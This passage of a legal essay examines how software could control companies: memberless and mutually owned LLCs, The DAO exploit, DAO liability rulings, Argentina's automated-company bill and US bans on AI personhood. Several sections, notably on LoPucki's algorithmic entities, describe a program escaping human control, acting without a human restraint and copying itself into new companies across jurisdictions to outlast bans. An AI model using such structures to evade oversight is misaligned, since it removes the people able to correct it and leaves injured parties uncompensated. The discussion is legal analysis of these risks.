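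A third version keeps human members but makes them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, and the agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. She then pays 20 of them a little more to promise always to vote no. The company still has human owners, but they can't interfere with the program. Four friends who all wanted the program left alone could get a similar result by requiring unanimity, though all four could later change their minds.

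### Would a court accept it?

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2018) argues, partly from definitions, that courts would reject the fourth step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", and Bayern quotes Scherer's conclusion that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". Scherer also points out that the statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggests to him that legislators expected people to have ultimate control. More broadly, he argues that a company with nobody in it is so far from anything the legislators intended that a court would call it absurd.

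Bayern has good answers on the details. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another part of the statute provides for a period without members. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, whatever pronouns the statute uses. Several states also let people register an LLC before it has any members and hold it until they need it. Legislators have therefore considered memberless companies and allowed them.

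But they seem to have had short gaps in mind. A shelf company does not yet have its first member, and a family company whose last surviving parent has died has no member until the children take over. These cases show that an LLC does not need a member at every moment, but they give less support to a company that is never meant to have one again.

Bayern's more practical argument is that a judge would probably not face the question until the company had been trading for some time. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot lives there. If they persuade a court that the LLC should have dissolved, it is unclear what should happen. Letting the seller take back the house and keep the money would be unfair, and the neighbours have not lost anything. Bayern (2019) adds in *Autonomous Legal Entities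 are Already Possible Under American Law* that it is hard to see why a court should forbid a company with no members but allow one with thousands of members who can never agree.

A dispute with neighbours is perhaps the easiest case Bayern could have chosen. Suppose instead that a badly installed vending machine falls on a customer, who wins $200,000 from a company with $5,000. The customer has good reason to look for a person behind the company to sue, and may not need to prove that the company is invalid. Bayern accepts that an LLC protects its members only from the company's debts and does not excuse anyone's own carelessness. A founder who released an unreasonably dangerous program could still be liable for negligence after leaving the company.

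No memberless company run by software appears to be publicly known, and no court appears to have ruled on one. PBS says courts have yet to uphold the two-company version, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* says only that a company run by a non-person "might be possible". Such a company could exist unnoticed, because an LLC does not have to file its operating agreement with the state. Bayern points out that a founder could also lie and name a member who does not exist.

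### States that compete for companies

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, fears that Bayern is largely right. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he finds the memberless version questionable but accepts the one in which two companies own each other. He calls a company an algorithmic entity if a program makes its decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify the program.

Bayern sees few dangers in such companies because, with the cooperation of one person or company, software can already do nearly everything they could do. LoPucki replies that the cooperating person is an important safeguard. Almost anyone would refuse to commit some cruel acts, and the police can threaten that person with prison. Neither restraint works on a program without a conscience or a body. Such a program can also copy itself into a new company within hours, whereas a human-run company would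 have to recruit someone to run the copy.

A company is useful to such a program because it provides a respectable identity. The program could extort bitcoin by locking people's files without a company, but it would need one to lease a warehouse, sue a supplier or open a bank account. The alternative would be to pretend to be a human being, and someone could always discover the deception.

LoPucki expects a legislative ban on these companies to fail because governments compete for registrations. A company can register in one place and operate in another, and the law where it is registered governs its internal affairs. Registration fees and company taxes made up 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. If one government adds a restriction, founders can register with another that has not, so the competition favours the governments that regulate least.

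He gives the example of a program that sets up a copy of its company in each of ten jurisdictions that are considering a ban. If each has a 90% chance of passing it, one copy will survive on average. The chance that at least one survives is about 65% if the ten decisions are independent. It would be lower if governments copied one another's bans, as they might after a scandal.

LoPucki tested Delaware's rule that directors must be human. Delaware law puts a corporation under a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's founding certificate. He registered BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that it had no board and that an LLC would manage it, and Delaware's Secretary of State accepted the filing. If this arrangement is valid, two corporations could manage each other, just as Bayern's two LLCs own each other. But the acceptance does not establish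 whether a court would uphold the arrangement, and a human could still manage the LLC.

LoPucki (2018) claimed in *Algorithmic entities*, a newspaper article for lawyers, that there was a consensus among legal scholars that anyone can lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. Scherer had been disputing this online since 2017, and LoPucki's longer article cites Scherer.

LoPucki's political predictions have a mixed record. He thought secrecy would protect algorithmic entities, since most states did not ask who controlled the companies they registered. He cited an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set companies up for clients. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. A bill to make American companies report their human owners had been stuck in Congress for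 years, and he cited an estimate that put an earlier version's chance of passing at 1%. Contrary to his prediction, Congress passed such a law in January 2021. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which brought the outcome closer to what he had predicted.

LoPucki probably overstates what a company gains by registering elsewhere. The law of the state where a company is registered governs how it makes decisions and who its members are, but not whether it may sell food, drive on the roads or dump waste in a river. A city that distrusted software-run vending machines could require a named person to hold the licence for each one, wherever the company was registered. LoPucki thinks companies might invoke their constitutional rights against some of these rules, but a licence requirement that applied to every operator would be hard to challenge that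 way.

### The DAO and its $50 million flaw

Bayern's companies use existing law to give effect to a program's decisions, but the first well-known DAO tried to do without company law altogether. It was an investment fund called The DAO, and it ran on Ethereum, a blockchain that records payments and can also store and run programs, known as smart contracts. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people sent The DAO about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. The fund had no board and no registered company behind it. Under its terms, the code took priority over any explanation of it in ordinary language.

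In June 2016 somebody found a flaw in the fund's withdrawal code, which sent the money before reducing the investor's balance. Suppose an investor with 100 ether withdraws them using a program that requests another withdrawal as soon as the payment arrives. The fund still shows a balance of 100, so it pays again. Thirty payments yield 3,000 ether. The attacker removed about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

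The attacker had arguably done nothing wrong under the fund's own terms, since the code permitted every withdrawal. A built-in delay prevented him from spending the money for several weeks, while Ethereum's developers and users argued about what to do. In July most of them adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which the investors could recover it. A minority refused on principle and kept running the old version, which survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

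The fund's programs had worked as written, but people were able to overrule them because a blockchain runs on software that people choose to install. Two years earlier, Bayern had similarly noted that Bitcoin's developers could change its rules and managed the community so that users upgraded together. The rescue was exceptional, though. The DAO held a sizeable share of all ether, and few users would rewrite a currency's history to save a vending machine company.

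### When token holders become partners

A DAO that never registers as a company is still subject to the law. In most American states, people who run a business together for profit form a general partnership, even if they sign nothing and don't know the term. A general partnership has no limited liability, so each partner can owe all of its debts. If the baker had started her bakery this way with a friend, both could have lost their houses to the injured cyclist's claim.

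Two American rulings in 2023 applied this kind of reasoning to the same DAO, which ran bZx, a service for lending and trading digital currencies. In 2021 a thief tricked one of its developers into opening a malicious email attachment and stole about $55 million. Customers sued, and in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* a federal court in California held that they had plausibly alleged a general partnership among the people who held the DAO's voting tokens. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it did not order any token holder to pay. But the ruling made it much riskier to hold such tokens. President Milei cites the ruling in his argument for automated companies, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026).

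In the second case, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sued the DAO for offering illegal trading. The founders of bZx had handed control to the DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, partly because they hoped regulators would find it harder to reach. The DAO had no office, so the commission submitted the court papers through the help chat on its website and posted them in its online forum. A judge accepted this and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people that can be sued under its common name. The commission counted token holders who had voted as members.

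Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, so in June 2023 the judge ruled against it by default, fined it $643,542 and ordered it to shut down its website. Bayern had warned that a software-run company will lose every case, however weak the claim, if it is not programmed to hire a lawyer when someone sues it.

### Laws written for DAOs

Registration solves the liability problem, and several states now offer it. Vermont passed a law in 2018 that allows an LLC to govern itself "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. Wyoming went further in 2021 by letting a DAO register as a kind of LLC. Dilendorf Law Firm's *Forming & Operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021) explains that the state's ordinary LLC law also applies to these companies. So their members get limited liability, which the members of bZx's DAO lacked.

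A Wyoming DAO can describe itself as "algorithmically managed". Coincub, a website about digital currencies, calls Wyoming's law the first to recognise software as a manager, although Vermont's arguably did so earlier. The law allows less independence than the phrase suggests. A DAO's smart contracts must be updatable, so its members cannot lock themselves out the way Bayern's founder does. The 2021 law also provided for dissolving a DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year.

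By June 2025 Tennessee and Utah had similar laws, according to *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*. Tennessee lets an LLC convert into a DAO and manage itself by smart contract. Utah treats the DAO as a separate type of legal person instead of putting it inside an LLC. The Marshall Islands passed a DAO law in 2022, and Argentina's bill for automated companies also contains articles on DAOs.

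This spread looks like the competition LoPucki described, with small jurisdictions offering new kinds of company to customers who mostly live elsewhere. The competition has not yet eliminated all the rules. The Marshall Islands requires large holders of voting power to identify themselves, and in 2024 Wyoming added a legal form for nonprofit DAOs that requires at least 100 members.

These laws deal mainly with groups of people who want to vote by computer. A DAO can have thousands of human owners and no AI, since most smart contracts follow simple rules, such as paying a supplier once a proposal gets enough votes. A DAO carries out decisions automatically, but somebody still has to make them.

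Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a plan by students to combine the two in a Wyoming DAO with an AI as its managing member. The human members would upload their values and aims, and the AI would act on them and record each decision on a blockchain. The company would start by inventing things and giving away the best of them. The clinic believes that the AI would need legal personhood to be a manager in its own name. Bayern's method avoids this problem because his program holds no office and the operating agreement treats its output as the company's decision.

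### Self-driving corporations

People who wanted software to be independent invented both devices. Larger companies may adopt something similar for more ordinary reasons. In "Self-Driving Corporations?" (2019), which Watson summarises, the law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expect AI to run subsidiaries (companies owned by other companies) first, and whole corporations later. A shipping group might let software run the subsidiary that owns one ship, while keeping a human board for the group itself.

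That arrangement is open to abuse, because the group could give the subsidiary a risky job and very little money, much as William Carlton did with his two-cab taxi companies. Armour and Eidenmüller suggest that courts could then pierce the corporate veil and make the parent company pay. For a corporation with no human directors, they would focus instead on the goals that people give the software, since a program may pursue a badly chosen goal too rigorously. They would make the company liable for the software's failures, rather than the software's supplier, and require the company to carry insurance.

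Insurance is perhaps the most useful of these proposals, because it would also work for a company without owners. The insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would want to inspect the software before covering it. A memberless company that nobody would insure could not legally trade. The price of the policy would then help restrain the company, much as the fear of prison or bankruptcy restrains people.

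Germany discourages owners from handing over control in a different way. LoPucki quotes a German rule that makes an LLC's shareholders pay for any resulting damage if they deliberately or recklessly leave its management to someone who cannot legally be a director. The rule refers to persons, so a court would have to decide whether it covers a program.

Watson doubts that replacing a board with software would change much. A book on robot law counts anything artificial as AI if it can weigh up its options and choose between them, and she observes that this definition fits a modern company quite well. The separation between companies and people is also old. A royal charter of 1568 made the investors in an English mining company "one body politic" with perpetual existence, and Watson traces the duty boards owe to a company's capital to the seventeenth century.

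Her history explains why the law can accommodate an automated company so easily, but it is less convincing as reassurance. The investors in 1568 were legally separate from their company, but they still met, argued and chose the people who ran it. A board that must serve the company's capital can still refuse to poison a river to increase that capital, and its members will have to live near the river afterwards. Bayern's devices remove these people, whereas the old charters only made them legally separate from the company.

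One compromise, proposed in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee 2025), would let a sufficiently advanced AI become a legal person and a manager, but only in private firms that are not corporations. Rhee argues that existing law already draws a suitable line, because corporations must have human managers while partnerships and LLCs can be managed by other companies. Corporations also tend to be more important, so their mistakes do more damage to outsiders. Rhee would allow AI managers only if they created more value than the same AI used as a tool.

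The line between corporations and other businesses is less firm than Rhee suggests. LoPucki's boardless corporation, if valid, shows a way around it. Many businesses that are not corporations are also very large, such as the financial data company Bloomberg, which is a limited partnership. A rule based on the number of customers or the amount of debt would follow Rhee's reasoning more closely than one based on legal form.

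### What still needs a human being

A program in control of an American company would still depend on people for several routine tasks:

- **A bank account.** Since 2018, federal rules have required American banks to identify an individual with significant responsibility for managing a company that opens an account. These checks can be weak. A researcher whose work LoPucki cites once opened an account at one of the five largest American banks for an anonymous Nevada company, with only a scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. But it was his own licence, and a program has none. It could keep its money in digital currency, as Bayern suggests, if its suppliers and customers agreed to use it.
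- **A registered agent.** The uniform act requires every LLC to maintain an office in the state and an agent who can receive legal papers. The agent can be another company, and many firms offer the service for a small annual fee. If the program forgets to pay, the agent can resign and the state can eventually dissolve the company.
- **Tax filing.** To get a tax number, a company must name a human being as its "responsible party" to the Internal Revenue Service. Two LLCs that own each other have a stranger problem. By default, the federal government ignores an LLC with a single owner and taxes the owner instead. Here the owner of A is B and the owner of B is A, so the rule goes round in a circle without finding a taxpayer. The companies could presumably choose to pay tax as corporations, but someone with authority would have to sign the form.
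- **A court.** American courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire one in advance, with the power only to respond to lawsuits.

None of these people has to own or control the company. LoPucki says a program can hire human agents to open accounts, meet customers and appear in court. *Algorithms as Legal Entities*, a post on a law journal's website, says that people who sign whatever an algorithm decides are mere formalities. But any of these people can refuse. Lawyers are not allowed to help a client commit fraud, and a bank that cannot identify who is behind an account may close it.

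A judge has power even over a company without members or managers, because a company owns its property only as long as courts recognise its claim. If a memberless vending machine company ignored a judgment, officers could seize the machines and the cash inside. Bitcoin would be harder to seize if only the program had the key. In a human-run company, a judge could jail the manager for contempt until he handed over the key.

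## Argentina's bill for automated companies

The American methods of creating companies without members rely on statutes written with people in mind. Argentina's government wants a company law that explicitly provides for automated companies. It sent a bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. The bill would replace a law in force since 1972.

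The government's published draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades*, is dated 28 May. Most of its 277 articles cover ordinary matters such as mergers, dividends and shareholders' meetings. The version filed the next day may differ in places, but Marval's summary of the bill agrees with the draft on automated companies, DAOs and single-member companies.

### A label for existing companies

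Article 14 of the draft defines an automated company as one that conducts its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other "human resources" for its ordinary operation. A corporation or a limited liability company can qualify, without becoming a new type of company, if its bylaws declare the automation and its name includes the word "Automatizada". The company is liable with its own assets for any harm its systems cause.

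This adds little legally. A company is a legal person and already owes its own debts, and article 102 would let the managers of any company use AI to carry out work or make decisions. A firm that employed one bookkeeper could leave everything else to the same software without meeting the definition. The label would let customers and suppliers know they were dealing with an automated company, but article 14 sets no penalty for omitting it. By contrast, the draft would make a liquidator who leaves out the words "in liquidation" liable for the resulting damage.

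Articles 258 to 265 create a new type of company, the Decentralized Autonomous Operational Company, or DAO company. Its governing rules, which the draft calls its protocol, can run wholly or partly by themselves, and technology must be essential to how the company is organized or governed. A firm that merely keeps its records on a blockchain does not qualify. The draft does not require automated companies to use a blockchain or DAO companies to use AI, though one company could be both.

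### Milei's non-human corporation

President Javier Milei presented the idea to an international audience in a *Financial Times* article in early June. He calls it the non-human corporation, a company run by AI agents in which human shareholders are optional. To argue for such companies, he cites the Dutch East India Company and the Californian ruling that exposed the token holders of bZx's DAO to unlimited liability.

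The ruling is a stronger argument for the draft than the historical comparison is. Few people will invest in a DAO if each of them might owe all its debts, and the draft would limit their losses to what they had agreed to contribute. Investors in the Dutch company lost much of their control within its first decade, but human directors ran it throughout, and the Dutch state could give those directors orders. The company is therefore a precedent for weak shareholders more than for absent ones, and it is not a precedent for absent managers.

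The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the *Financial Times*, and Milei answered him. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now works at Microsoft, objected too. In *Homo Deus* (2016), Harari had already imagined an algorithm with legal status that owned a venture capital fund and obeyed no human. Suleyman had argued in a 2025 essay that developers should build AI for people, not to be a person. Harari's organization, Sapienship, has also published a paper on legal personhood for AI.

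The draft does not make AI a legal person, so a program cannot become a member or an administrator (the draft's term for a director or manager). People who object to treating AI as a person therefore have more reason to object to Milei's phrase than to the draft. But this restriction would do little to reassure them if the company itself had no human owners or managers, so it matters how many people the draft actually requires.

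### Are shareholders optional?

Article 1 requires "one or more persons" who agree to contribute to a lawful business, share in its benefits and bear its losses. Article 10 requires the bylaws to identify them, with a name, address and tax details for a human member and registration details for a company. An automated company would therefore need at least one member to register, but that member would not have to be human, as is already the case in Delaware.

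The rules for DAO companies are stricter on this point. Only people or companies with verified identities can acquire a share, which would exclude the anonymous token holders common in existing DAOs. The system must also always be able to link each share to its holder. If the protocol is not yet running when the company registers, these checks and links must work within six months or the company can lose its registration. Changing the protocol to remove the checks is grounds for dissolving the company.

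It is less clear what would happen if an ordinary company's only member left later, as the founder does in Bayern's method. Article 145 lets the bylaws allow a member to withdraw without giving a reason, provided she gives up the value of her share and has no outstanding obligations. Article 153 does not list the loss of the last member as a ground for dissolution. Under article 155, the company survives if there is doubt about whether a ground exists.

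A founder could try to combine these rules to leave a company with no members. Her case would probably be weaker than in the United States, where the model law expressly allows a company 90 days without members. Article 1 defines a company by its members, and with none left, nobody could approve the accounts or replace the administrators. Article 153 dissolves a company if its decision-making bodies stay paralysed for a year, the paralysis endangers its operations, and neither a court nor an arbitrator can fix the problem. Article 153 might not apply if a program kept the company's vending machines full, because the paralysis would arguably not endanger its operations.

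### Two companies that own each other

Article 24 offers a neater route, because it never leaves a company without a member. It lets companies be members of other companies, and specifically lets one single-member company be a member of another. Current law does not let one single-member company found another, and Marval lists this among the bill's notable changes.

Suppose Ana registers company A and becomes its only member. Company A then registers company B and becomes B's only member. Ana then transfers all her shares in A to B. Each company now has exactly one member, as article 1 requires, and neither member is human. The same method would work with more companies, for example with A owning B, B owning C and C owning A.

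The draft does not mention rings, so we can only infer that article 24 would permit one. The present law restricts reciprocal shareholdings between companies, but article 270 would repeal that law, and the draft's section on relations between companies contains no equivalent restriction. Under article 2, judges would also have to interpret mandatory rules narrowly and treat a doubtful rule as one that the bylaws can change. To stop Ana, a judge would have to find a prohibition elsewhere.

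There are a few places to look:

- **The rules on a company's own shares.** A company can acquire its own shares only in limited cases, and it cannot vote them. A owns B, and B owns A, so a judge might decide that A was holding its own shares through B. Nobody could then vote in A.
- **The ban on hidden members.** If Ana kept giving the orders, a court could treat her as a concealed member. The draft forbids this and makes a concealed member liable without limit.
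- **Piercing the corporate veil.** Under article 3, a judge can disregard the company's separate personality if someone uses it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of bad intent. The judge can then extend liability to the members, to whoever controls the company, or to anyone who made the abuse possible in bad faith.

The second and third of these apply to a founder who misuses the ring, but they would be less useful against one who really had walked away and meant no harm.

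Even a valid ring would not put software in sole charge if each company still needed a human administrator. Suppose Ana administers A and her friend Bruno administers B. As A's representative, Ana votes A's shares in B, so she can reappoint Bruno and raise his pay, and he can do the same for her. The ring has no human owners to receive its profits, but Ana and Bruno can still take them as salaries. Such a ring might appeal more to two managers who don't want to answer to shareholders than to an independent AI.

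### Did the original draft require a responsible human?

Article 88 of the draft puts every company under one or more administrators, who can be human beings or legal persons. If an administrator is a company, article 92 requires it to appoint one human being to do the job permanently. A DAO company cannot be an administrator of another company. These rules conflict with iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), which reports that the original bill did not require anyone to be responsible for an automated company.

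These rules are among the general provisions, so they also apply to an automated company, which is an ordinary company with a label. Article 102 lets administrators leave decisions to AI, but they must configure and supervise it, and using it does not reduce their liability. On a plain reading, then, the draft of 28 May already required at least one human administrator.

iProfesional's account is still not baseless, because the founders might be able to opt out. Under article 2, bylaws override the draft's rules unless a rule is mandatory. The simplified joint-stock company has even more freedom. The general provisions, including articles 88 and 92, apply to it only if its members have not agreed otherwise. Its legal representation "may" be in the hands of human beings, whereas in a DAO company it "must" be. A founder could argue that her bylaws had lawfully replaced the administrators with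 a program.

She would have to explain some articles that seem to count against her argument. The bylaws must set out how the company is administered, and the company must publish the names of the people who administer it when it registers. Article 92 is also phrased as a duty. Still, it would be strange for the one human safeguard in an automated company to depend on a dispute over which rules are defaults.

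A separate rule, article 260, requires DAO companies to have one or more human legal representatives. Some accounts say it requires human administrators, but a representative has the narrower job of signing for the company and binding it in dealings that need a human being. The representative need not decide anything, since the protocol can do that. Outsiders can therefore find a human being who represents the company, though that person may not be able to overrule the program.

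### From the Senate hearing to Bullrich's announcement

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, took the bill to the Senate's committee on general legislation on 24 June. He said there was no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). An AI agent might well make fewer mistakes than a tired employee, so this is a fair point about the software, but it does not settle who pays for a mistake when there is no careless employee to sue.

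Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The draft addresses money laundering most fully, at least for DAO companies. A DAO company that has to register with the financial intelligence unit must identify its members and make one of its human representatives the compliance officer. An ordinary automated company must name its members in its bylaws and announce them publicly, but the name may reveal little if a member is another company.

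The worry about state control has a firmer basis. The draft forbids public registries to add their own conditions and gives them only 24 hours from filing to check a simplified joint-stock company's formalities and register it. Permanent supervision applies mainly to corporations in specially regulated industries and companies that offer shares to the public. Inspectors would need a court order to examine any parts of a DAO company's protocol that were trade secrets. A regulator who suspected that an automated company was dangerous would therefore have to rely on the laws for the company's industry.

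The bill by itself would probably have little effect on jobs, because a company that can operate without employees doesn't need a special law to stop hiring them. The label it requires in automated companies' names might even help a future government count or tax them.

The bill then stalled for several weeks. The government's allies revived it in committee on 11 August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). La Prensa's *Senado* (2026) reports clashing views on automated companies and DAOs. The experts at a later session also disagreed, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026).

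On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, told the committee that automated companies would need a responsible person, human or legal. She wanted "a concrete, physical, human control", so that someone would still be responsible if one of these companies caused a disaster. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) describes this requirement as the main change the government made in response to its critics.

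Her proposal is less of a reversal than it sounds. According to iProfesional, she wanted the administration of an automated company to include at least one legal person with enough expertise to control automated systems. A legal person can be another company. If article 92 stays in the bill, that company must appoint a human being, as the draft already required. If the final wording omits this requirement, two automated companies could each serve as the responsible person for the other, satisfying the new safeguard without involving a human. The most useful change would be to make articles 88 and 92 expressly mandatory for every automated company, so that no bylaws could remove them.

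A competing bill in the lower house has "human responsibility" in its title. Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* would modernize the existing companies law, while the government's bill would repeal it. Like the government's bill, the competing bill covers automated companies and DAOs and provides for registration within 24 hours. It adds rules for identifying a company's real owners, which could make a ring harder to hide. Its sponsors evidently accept that automated companies should exist, so the argument in Congress is largely about who owns them and who is responsible for them.

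When Bullrich spoke, the exact wording of her amendment was still under discussion, and the Senate was not expected to vote before the second week of September. The bill was still pending in late September.

### Who pays for $1 million of damage?

Suppose an automated warehouse company has $10,000 in assets, and one of its robots starts a fire that destroys a neighbour's building worth $1 million. The company owes the neighbour the full amount under article 14, but it can pay only $10,000, so the neighbour has to cover the other $990,000.

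The company's owner normally does not owe it. Article 18 limits her liability to what she agreed to contribute. If she promised $20,000 and has paid in only $5,000, she can be made to pay the other $15,000, which brings the neighbour's total to $25,000. Members can set the company's capital at any amount, so a cautious owner would promise very little. Article 14 does not require insurance, although a $1 million policy would cover the neighbour's loss in full.

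The human administrator is the next possible defendant. Under article 101 she is liable only for damage she causes deliberately or carelessly, and she does not guarantee the company's debts. If she ignored three warnings that the robot's battery was overheating, she could owe the whole $990,000. If she chose reputable software, tested it and checked the alerts, and the battery caught fire anyway, she owes nothing. Article 102 only prevents her from arguing that supervision was the AI's job.

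If the administrator is a company, the neighbour can sue both that company and its human representative over the representative's carelessness. Suppose the administrator has $10,000 and the representative has $200,000 in savings. The warehouse company's own assets bring the total to $220,000, so even a successful claim leaves most of the loss unpaid. Bullrich's requirement of expertise would not change this total, because a highly competent management company may have no money.

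Anyone harmed by a DAO company has fewer people to sue. Under article 262, the company is liable with its own assets, even when the protocol caused the damage automatically. Its representative is liable only if she acted deliberately, abused her powers, or broke the law, the bylaws or her instructions. Ordinary carelessness is not listed, although a lawyer might argue that it breaches a general legal duty.

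The promoter, who sets up the DAO company, does not guarantee its debts in the long term either, although accounts of the bill differ on this. Article 262 makes her liable without limit, but only for obligations she takes on to create and register the company. If she owes a programmer $3,000 for that work, the company takes over the debt when it registers, and she is released. Her role as promoter does not make her liable for a fire a year later.

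The table covers cases where every contribution is fully paid and no judge pierces the corporate veil. The last two rows show two possible readings of Bullrich's announcement.

| Version | The company pays | Who could owe the other $990,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft: registered automated company, careful administrator | $10,000 | Nobody |
| Draft: registered automated company, careless administrator | $10,000 | The administrator, if her carelessness caused the fire |
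| Draft: company that never registered, one owner | $10,000 | The owner |
| Draft: DAO company | $10,000 | The representative, but only for deliberate harm, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the bylaws or instructions |
| Bullrich's change, if the responsible person answers only for fault | $10,000 | The responsible person, if careless |
| Bullrich's change, if the responsible person guarantees the company's debts | $10,000 | The responsible person in every case |

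The third row is based on the rules for simple companies, which also cover founders who abandon registration. If there were two owners, each would owe half of the remaining $990,000 unless they had agreed otherwise. Registration therefore greatly benefits the owner of a risky automated company and requires very little from her in return.

Bullrich's promise to make responsibility "much more" solid could mean either of the last two rows. If the responsible person is liable only when at fault, the careful administrator's neighbour still gets only $10,000 for his burnt building. A full guarantee would compensate him up to the amount the guarantor could pay, but few people would accept the post without insurance or a large fee. An automated company would then have to pay for its risks in advance, much as it would under a compulsory insurance rule.

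## Bans on AI legal personhood, and the case for granting it

Argentina's Congress is debating companies run by software, while four American states, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have passed laws denying that an AI is a legal person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of research on these laws, counts such bills in twelve states since 2022, including these four. None of the four laws prevents an AI from controlling a company, which is already a legal person.

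### The four laws in force

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, when AI was a side issue. Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the farming industry had raised the matter with the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, because it feared that animals would be granted legal personhood. Nichols also warned her colleagues about a tree that owned itself and a planned Texas brothel with robot workers. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", wording that covered humans and arguably companies. Within a week she returned with a version that said "nonhuman animals" and protected companies.

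Under the law, AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho", but nothing in it "revokes the status of legal person" of any corporation or "other legal or business entity" that Idaho recognized before 1 July 2022. Read literally, this exception might exclude companies founded later. A judge would more likely take it to cover the kinds of company that existed then, since the literal reading would put the legal status of every newer company in doubt. Those kinds included LLCs, so the law does not stop a founder from putting a program in control of one.

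Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, sees the same opening. In *The Personhood Predicament*, a June 2026 law firm podcast with Caravello, she imagines a corporation that owns only an AI model and acts only through it. She doubts that the laws are "ironclad" against such an arrangement.

North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) changes the definition of "person" in the state's code. The term includes an "organization" but not AI. The code's definition of an organization, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers LLCs and "any legal or commercial entity", so it could include an entity run by a program. According to Liebman, the original bill would also have denied personhood to corporations. Legislators removed that provision, which would have prevented program-run entities from qualifying as persons but also taken away the legal status that ordinary businesses rely on.

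Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) has the broadest wording. Government bodies, including the courts and the legislature, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, weather, astronomical objects and eight other categories. The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual", so an AI cannot have even the limited rights of a company.

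Someone could use Utah's ban on AI legal personhood to challenge an AI-run company, arguing that a court recognizes the AI as a person whenever it enforces the company's lease. The argument would probably fail, because the lease belongs to the company and gives the AI no rights. The law's sponsor, Walt Brooks, said his bill identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it", but Utah still treats corporations and DAOs as persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, challenged the law in January 2025. A trial court dismissed the case that May without ruling on whether the law was valid.

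Tennessee's law took effect as a public act in April 2026, after the House approved it by 93 votes to 2. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the word "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". As filed, *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) defined the term to include "a corporation, firm, company, or association".

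Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives AI chief executives as one reason for the bill. But the new definition keeps an AI out of an executive post only if another Tennessee law reserves that post for a "person". Tennessee's DAO law lets an algorithm help run a legal person, though the algorithm cannot be a legal person itself.

### Ohio's attempt to keep AI out of management

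Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity and void any such appointment. The law could not recognize an AI as "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", and whatever an AI produces or manages would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill had its first hearing in October 2025 and had stalled in committee by June 2026, according to Forrest and Caravello. Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would also bar AI from company office.

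The bill would bar an AI from managing a company, but its text does not require a human manager, so two LLCs could still manage each other. Scott Caravello, Forrest's co-host, however, thinks the bill would require a human manager even if a company's only asset were an AI.

The bill also allows a corporation to be the "owner" of an AI. If a company owns the program that makes its decisions, the company also owns everything the program earns, must supervise the program, and must pay for any harm it causes. These rules are sensible for a bakery with a human owner, but they make a company without people responsible for supervising itself.

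| Arrangement | The four laws in force | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|
| An AI rents a shop in its own name | Blocked | Blocked |
| A company formally appoints an AI as manager | Blocked only if another law says the manager must be a "person" | Blocked |
| A human manager approves whatever the AI decides | Allowed | Allowed if the supervision is adequate |
| A memberless LLC has an agreement to follow a program's decisions | Not addressed | Unclear, because the program might have a "similar role" to a manager |

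In the last case, even a victory for the state might change little. The bill would cancel the program's appointment, but it would not dissolve the company or require it to find a human manager. The bill would do more for someone the company has injured, because a court could make the people behind an AI company pay if they had deliberately given it too little money to cover the damage. The owner of the building that burned down in the Argentine example could pursue those people, if he could prove that they had underfunded the company deliberately.

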